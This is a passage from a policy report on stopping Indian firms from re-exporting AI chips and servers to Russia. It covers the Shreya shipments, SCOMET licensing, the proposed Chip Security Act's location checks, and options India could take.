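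The framework for an interim trade agreement that the two governments announced in February 2026 is more specific about goods. Under it, they "will significantly increase trade in technology products", including graphics processing units and other goods for data centres. "Will" is stronger than "intend to", but the text gives no quantity or date, and the framework is not itself a treaty. Even if a final agreement repeated the sentence word for word, it would be hard to say what would breach it.

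The framework also mentions cooperation on export controls and investment screening, in a passage about "non-market policies of third parties", which most readers would take to mean China. This is the more relevant commitment for diversion, because cooperation could include sharing the names of suspicious buyers or jointly checking whether an imported server is still where its buyer said it would be. It could also mean only regular meetings. The framework does not specify which, and it contains no promise by India to refuse exports to Russia.

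India then joined Pax Silica, an American-led group of countries that wants secure supply chains for AI, from minerals to chips and data centres. The United States launched it in December 2025 without India, which signed its declaration in New Delhi on 20 February 2026. Members declare that they will work together on investment and keep sensitive technology away from countries of concern. The declaration is political, and an Indian customs officer could not use it, or India's membership of the Wassenaar Arrangement, as grounds to stop a shipment.

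The binding rules are still BIS's export regulations in the United States and the SCOMET list in India, which each government can change without the other's agreement. Good relations may influence how officials use these powers and may help explain why India is not among the five countries in the November rule. But BIS included Singapore in that rule even though Singapore had signed the Pax Silica declaration before India did.

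## Proposals to stop Indian firms becoming transit points

The Indian government does not appear to have published a proposal aimed at re-exports of AI chips. Most of its announced plans for SCOMET licensing would speed it up. The proposal closest to becoming law is the American Chip Security Act, which would require a way to check where advanced chips are after they leave the United States. On 8 December 2026 it was still a draft, inside a defence bill awaiting votes in Congress. Indian researchers have suggested milder steps, such as contracts that make resellers pay if their goods reach Russia.

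### The Indian government's plans

The foreign ministry has given little sign that it thinks the rules need changing. In July 2026, asked about allegations by Amnesty International, it said India's dual-use exports fully complied with the country's global obligations, according to PTI's *India's Dual-Use Exports Fully Comply with Global Obligations* (2026).

The officials who run the licensing system mainly want it to move faster. Santosh Sarangi, who then headed the Directorate General of Foreign Trade (DGFT), said it was working to liberalise "a whole lot of sectors" for companies with a record of responsible exports, India Seatrade News reported. He was probably speaking on 30 January 2024, the date given in the DGFT's *National Conference on Strategic Trade Controls (NCSTC) Agenda* (2024). Two years later Lav Agarwal, then Director General, wrote in the preface to the DGFT's 2026 handbook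 that compliance should not become a barrier to innovation or ease of doing business. The DGFT's conference that month had sessions on semiconductors and supply-chain security, according to TaxTMI, so officials are at least discussing the right sectors.

In October 2026 the commerce minister, Piyush Goyal, called for the inter-ministerial committee to meet weekly if necessary, instead of monthly, to clear a backlog of SCOMET applications (IANS, *Piyush Goyal launches National Strategic Trade Command Centre to boost data-driven monitoring*, 2026).

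In August the defence ministry, which licenses munitions separately, extended its general licence for defence exports from two years to three and opened it to more countries, but excluded "sensitive nations" and those under UN sanctions, according to Business Standard's *Govt eases defence export SOP, widens open general export licence ambit* (2026). The exclusion is relevant to AI servers because it shows that India will treat some destinations as sensitive even if the UN Security Council has not sanctioned them.

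Faster licensing need not make diversion easier. If the DGFT spends less time on a chemicals company that has supplied the same German factory for years, officials have more time to check exports to an unknown trader in Moscow. None of the six general authorisations covers AI chips, so selling them to a new buyer still requires an individual licence.

The two aims would conflict if the committee, under pressure to clear the backlog, approved doubtful sales before the Indian embassy had finished its enquiries, or if the DGFT opened a general authorisation to Category 7. Sarangi's idea of rewarding a good record also has a weakness, because an official who considered only Indian law might have counted Shreya's record in its favour. By April 2024 the company had been selling technology to Russia for about nineteen months without any known Indian penalty.

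### Data projects that could expose re-exports

Goyal was speaking at the launch of the National Strategic Trade Command Centre, which combines information from several government trade systems and displays it on dashboards for senior officials. Its stated purpose is to show trends, delays and the performance of export schemes. Officials could also use it to compare imports and exports of AI servers, if the records identify the server model.

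That comparison would have been revealing in 2024, when up to four in five imported Dell servers of the model Shreya exported may have gone on to Russia. The imports began in March and the large exports in April, so an official who compared the records each month might have noticed by early summer. The government already holds these records, so comparing them probably requires no change in the law.

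Tracing individual servers would require further rules. The DGFT could use its import policy to make each import authorisation conditional on reporting resales. Customs could require exporters to give the authorisation and serial numbers when a server leaves India, but it would have to change its export declaration. Importers and distributors would bear most of the cost, since they would have to track every machine they sold. Had these rules been in force in 2024, officials would have learned who supplied Shreya, which is still not publicly known, but the reporting requirements alone would not have made the exports unlawful.

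A more promising project would link customs codes to the SCOMET list. Bhandari reported in June 2025 that Indian customs authorities were trying to do this. The first six digits of a customs code follow an international standard, and India adds the last two. If customs linked the code for processing units to the SCOMET entries for computers, its software could warn an officer whenever somebody declared such a machine for export. The officer would then ask for a licence or an explanation of why the machine did not need one.

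The warning would also flag ordinary office servers, because they share a tariff code with AI servers. India could create a separate code for servers with covered chips, but it would have to amend its customs tariff, and an exporter could still choose the wrong code. Customs officers and sellers of ordinary servers would bear most of the burden.

All 1,111 of Shreya's servers might have triggered such a warning. An officer would then have had good reason to stop the first shipment and have the server classified if Shreya had no licence, but the warning would have made no difference if it had one.

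### Suggestions from Indian researchers

Bhandari, the Carnegie India researcher, has published several of the available suggestions, and these have become more specific over time. In November 2023 Bhandari recommended only that India take more care at customs, without saying how. The 2025 memo proposes contracts that make the parties liable if goods go to Russia.

Under such a contract, Dell's Indian subsidiary might require a distributor to pay a fixed sum for every server that reaches a prohibited country. The distributor would put the same clause in its contract with the next reseller, and so on down the chain. As Bhandari points out, this would not require amending the SCOMET rules. Sellers would pay for the legal work and the checks, and honest resellers would take on a risk they could not fully control.

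The clause would bind only buyers whose sellers included it in their contracts. Under Indian contract law, the stated sum is also only a maximum, and a court can award a lower amount that it considers reasonable. Dell told Bloomberg that it already required distributors and resellers to follow export controls, but this evidently did not stop the 2024 shipments. A large fixed payment might have made a reseller more careful, but whether the clause would have bound Shreya depends on unpublished contracts.

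Another approach is to teach companies the American rules. India and the United States created the Strategic Trade Dialogue in March 2023. *U.S.-India Tech Partnership Through the Lens of U.S. Export Controls* (Bhandari, 2024) describes the workshops the Dialogue has since held in Bengaluru, New Delhi and other cities. The workshops are cheap and need no new law, but they had been running for about a year when Shreya began its large shipments. They can help only companies that do not already know the rules. In 2025, Bhandari was unsure whether the Dialogue would continue under TRUST, the technology partnership the two governments launched that year.

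Bhandari's memo also treats the voluntary disclosure scheme that the DGFT introduced in 2024 as a way to strengthen controls. The scheme is already in force, and Bhandari notes that it covers some exports of unlisted goods, mainly those connected with weapons of mass destruction. It would have made little difference in Shreya's case, because a company that believes its exports are lawful sees no reason to report them.

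The memo expresses the most doubt about bringing the SCOMET list into line with American law, which it calls "harder to imagine". Three months later India adopted the American formula for its own chip control, but not the American list of destinations, so the prediction was partly right.

In *Navigating Export Controls in U.S.-India Relations* (2025), Dhruva Jaishankar of the think tank ORF America wants India and the United States to go further and reduce or harmonise their export controls, so that India can get strategic technology more easily. His proposal is about access, but it is linked to diversion because Washington would find it easier to relax its rules for India if it trusted India to control what left the country.

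### The Chip Security Act

Members of Congress introduced the Chip Security Act in May 2025. By July 2026 lawmakers had moved to put it in the annual defence bill with two other chip measures, and Beijing had denounced the plan as a threat to global supply chains (Chow 2026, *Beijing denounces US chip curbs as threat to global supply chains*). Tim Scott, the last senator whose approval the sponsors needed, agreed on 3 December (Faisal 2026, *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China*).

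The leaders of the Senate Armed Services Committee (2026) released the negotiated text of the defence bill on 8 December. AIAIAI.FYI's *House defense bill adds AI Overwatch, Chip Security and Match Acts* (2026) confirmed that it included the Chip Security Act and relayed a Bloomberg report that Congress was on track to pass the measures within days. Shepardson and Freifeld's *US House set to consider defense bill with new China chip restrictions* (2026) reported that the House could vote that week. The bill would then need the Senate's approval and the president's signature. Congress has passed a defence bill every year for more than half a century, so the Act has a better chance of becoming law than most draft legislation.

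The best guide to how the Act would work is the version that the House Foreign Affairs Committee passed in March 2026, though negotiators may have changed it since. Rehman (2026) quotes its main provisions in *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act*. Within a year of the Act becoming law, the Commerce Department would have to require a "chip security mechanism" on covered chips that are exported, re-exported or transferred within a foreign country. The mechanism would have to let officials reliably verify, as far as practicable, whether a chip had been illegally diverted.

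The department could choose periodic inspections of the site where the chips are supposed to be. Other options include written statements by companies and location signals from the chips themselves, according to Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026). Location signals give officials stronger evidence than written statements because they do not depend on the company's honesty, and a company that intends to divert chips can sign a false statement.

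A location check can use the time a signal takes to travel. A computer at a known address in Mumbai sends a message to the chip, which returns a reply that only that chip could have produced. Light travels about 300 kilometres in a millisecond (a thousandth of a second), and no signal can go faster. If the reply arrives within 10 milliseconds, the signal has had at most 5 milliseconds to travel each way, so the chip is at most 1,500 kilometres away. Moscow is about 5,000 kilometres from Mumbai, so a reply from there would take at least 33 milliseconds.

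The method can rule out locations more reliably than it can confirm one. Real networks are slower than light in a vacuum, so a late reply could come from a distant chip or from a nearby one on a congested network. A chip that does not reply may be in Moscow or may be switched off, so someone has to check in person.

The Semiconductor Industry Association, an American trade group that includes Nvidia, opposed the bill in March 2026 and called its tracking requirements "potentially infeasible". But Bill Foster, a Democratic congressman who co-sponsors the bill, said in November that Nvidia representatives had told him privately, though not in writing, that the company could carry them out. Nvidia then weakened the association's objection by announcing that certain cloud companies outside the United States would have to use its Fleet Intelligence tool, which verifies the identity and location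 of Nvidia products for BIS audits (IANS, *Nvidia tightens checks on overseas AI chips*, 2026).

Rehman, who has no legal training, makes the more practical criticism that the March text provides for periodic inspections but does not require them to be random or at short notice, so an operator that knew the date could prepare. This seems right, and it matters most if the Commerce Department chooses inspections over location signals.

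### What chip tracking would mean in India

The Act would apply to the chips themselves, so it would take effect in India without any decision by the Indian government. Chip makers would pay to develop the mechanisms, and Indian data centres would have to either keep the chips able to report or admit inspectors. Resellers could also face costs, because the March text covers re-exports and transfers within a country. For example, a Pune company selling an older H100 server to a neighbour might first have to add a tracking mechanism to it.

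It is less clear how inspections would work in India. The March text refers to audits at the user's "approved destination". But most H100s can go to India without an American licence, so there may be no document that approves a particular address.

Indian law could also hinder inspections. Companies need the DGFT's permission before they agree to let foreigners inspect SCOMET items or see the records. The DGFT's 2026 handbook still describes the application, which includes a profile of the foreign visitor and a scanned passport. Having to get permission for each visit would make surprise inspections nearly impossible. The DGFT could solve this by amending paragraph 10.08 of the Handbook of Procedures to allow a standing approval for a named data centre. It would also have to decide whether automatic location reports count as access to records.

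With tracking, the chips in the servers Shreya shipped in 2024 would have reported from Russia or stopped reporting, though this would not have blocked the shipments themselves. If Shreya shipped at an even rate, about 220 servers left each month. An alert after the first month would have come too late for those, but Dell and its distributors could have stopped supplying Shreya before most of the other 890 left. Written statements would have been much less useful. Nvidia's Fleet Intelligence rule would probably not have applied, because it covers companies that rent out computing power, and Shreya was selling servers.

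The other two measures in the defence bill affect India less directly. The AI Overwatch Act would ban sales of chips as powerful as Nvidia's Blackwell generation to China and other countries of concern for at least 18 months. That would rule out licences for those chips and could make diverted ones more valuable, including any in India. The MATCH Act deals with chipmaking equipment. Chris McGuire, a former White House official, told Reuters that the bill would also require the Commerce Department to control remote access to AI chips. BIS introduced such a control in November, so the bill would mainly make that control harder to withdraw.

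### Building on existing Indian rules

India could also prevent diversion by extending rules it already has. The measures in the table are options that follow from existing law and practice, not proposals by a particular government or author.

| Measure | What India would have to change | Who would bear most of the cost |
|---|---|---|
| Proof that the supplier country permits each re-export of a listed chip or server | Handbook of Procedures | Exporters, who might need an American licence as well as an Indian one |
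| Screening against the Common High Priority List | Customs' screening system, or export policy under the 1992 Act if the goods are to need a licence | Customs and sellers of ordinary electronics |
| Routine checks after delivery | Licence conditions | Indian embassies and foreign buyers |
| Compulsory compliance programmes for traders | Handbook of Procedures or the conditions for importing servers | Small resellers |
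| Clearer transit rules and wider brokering rules | Handbook of Procedures for transit, and the WMD Act for brokering | Freight companies and merchanting traders |
| Sharing customs data with Washington | An agreement between the governments | Customs, and exporters whose business data it covers |

**Proof of permission.** The DGFT already asks for the supplier country's licence, or evidence about its re-export rules, when companies use two of its general authorisations. It could ask for the same in applications to export chips or servers under Category 7. Many H100s entered India without an American licence, so exporters often could not rely on the original import papers and would have to show that the new sale was allowed. BIS would almost certainly have refused permission for Shreya's sales, so a strict rule covering powerful computers would have stopped them, but only if Shreya had applied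 for an Indian licence.

**Screening.** The Common High Priority List identifies goods by customs code, so software can easily check shipments against it. Shreya's code was on the list, and officers could have examined every shipment. But a match would not have given them the power to stop goods that complied with Indian law. For that, India would have to require a licence for listed goods. Requiring one for every country would cover a large amount of harmless trade, while requiring one only for destinations India considered sensitive would mean openly singling out Russia.

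The DGFT could routinely check on AI servers after delivery, for instance by having embassy staff look for a sample of them six months later. Buyers of SCOMET items already promise to help with any checks the Indian government wants to make. If Shreya had a licence, a visit in Moscow might have established who was using the servers. That could have prevented later shipments, though it would not have recovered the earlier ones. A user could also move a server the day after a visit.

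Companies need a compliance programme for most general authorisations, but a trader can apply for an ordinary licence without one. A compulsory programme would make a named employee responsible for classifying each server and checking the buyer. That might have forced Shreya to consider the older computer rule in 2024, but not American law, which the DGFT's model checklist leaves out.

**Transit and brokering.** The DGFT could publish a procedure for listed goods that only pass through India, and Parliament could make the brokering rule expressly cover sales between two foreign countries. Neither change would have affected Shreya's servers, which companies imported and then exported in the ordinary way. The changes would matter more if tighter checks at Indian ports led traders to arrange the same sales from abroad.

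**Sharing customs data.** Indian customs could send BIS its records of AI server exports, including the buyer and the value. With those records, American officials might have learned of Shreya's sales within weeks. But Bloomberg found the shipments in data from commercial trade-tracking firms, so American officials could apparently have found them too. Lack of attention may have been a bigger problem in this case than lack of data.

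### Objections and replies

The first objection is that India would in effect be enforcing foreign sanctions. This is a serious problem for a rule that requires American permission for every re-export. Washington would refuse nearly all sales of AI servers to Russia, so its decision would settle those cases before the Indian committee had considered them. If Washington later added another country to its restrictions, India's policy would change automatically.

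Supporters could reply that the DGFT already asks for evidence of re-export restrictions in some cases, and that India would not be naming any country. But the existing rule does not require the DGFT to refuse a licence because of a foreign restriction. India could keep this discretion by requiring exporters of AI servers to disclose the restriction and letting the committee decide whether to grant the licence. Such a rule would stop fewer sales, but officials could no longer approve one without knowing that it might lead to sanctions. The objection does not apply to the customs-code project, which would only help India enforce its own list.

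Requiring extra documents for Category 7 exports would burden few electronics companies, because few products contain a chip above India's threshold. Checks based on customs codes would burden far more, including sellers of ordinary servers.

Experience with American controls suggests that counting licences can understate the burden on companies. In 2022, BIS reviewed licence applications for exports to India worth $1.4 billion, about 3 percent of American exports there. Bhandari thinks it plausible that complex rules kept other companies from applying. Indian exporters might react the same way, so a short list of covered server models would be more useful to them than another form.

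The DGFT and customs may also be unable to carry out these proposals. The backlog that Goyal wants to clear suggests that the licensing committee is already struggling, and embassies may not have the staff for monthly visits to buyers abroad. Customs may well be able to record shipments, as people Bhandari consulted believed, but officers would need separate skills to recognise an H100 server.

The DGFT could make that task much easier with little effort by publishing a ruling that a server with eight H100s counts as one computer, and by giving customs the names of the common models that need a licence. Shreya declared its servers under their real model name, so an officer with such a list would not have had to calculate anything. The list would not catch false declarations, but it would help customs deal with accurately declared exports like Shreya's, which are the kind on record.

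Finally, critics can argue that the trade would move to other countries, and some of it probably would, since Russia has also bought sensitive goods through several of them. Traders might also make goods in India instead of shipping them through it. Bhandari mentions Russian groups that tried to set up electronics factories in India to supply Russia. The SCOMET list would still apply, because it also covers servers built in India.

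India would have a reason to act even if Russia obtained just as many chips elsewhere. Business Standard's *Nvidia halts shipments of AI servers to four Southeast Asian countries* (2026) reports that Nvidia asked its manufacturing partners to halt server shipments to Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Indonesia after the American rule of November 2026, which BIS justified by the risk of diversion. If India came under the same restrictions, a few resellers could cut off the supply of new chips to legitimate data centres in Mumbai and Chennai, which have far more business at stake than the resellers do.
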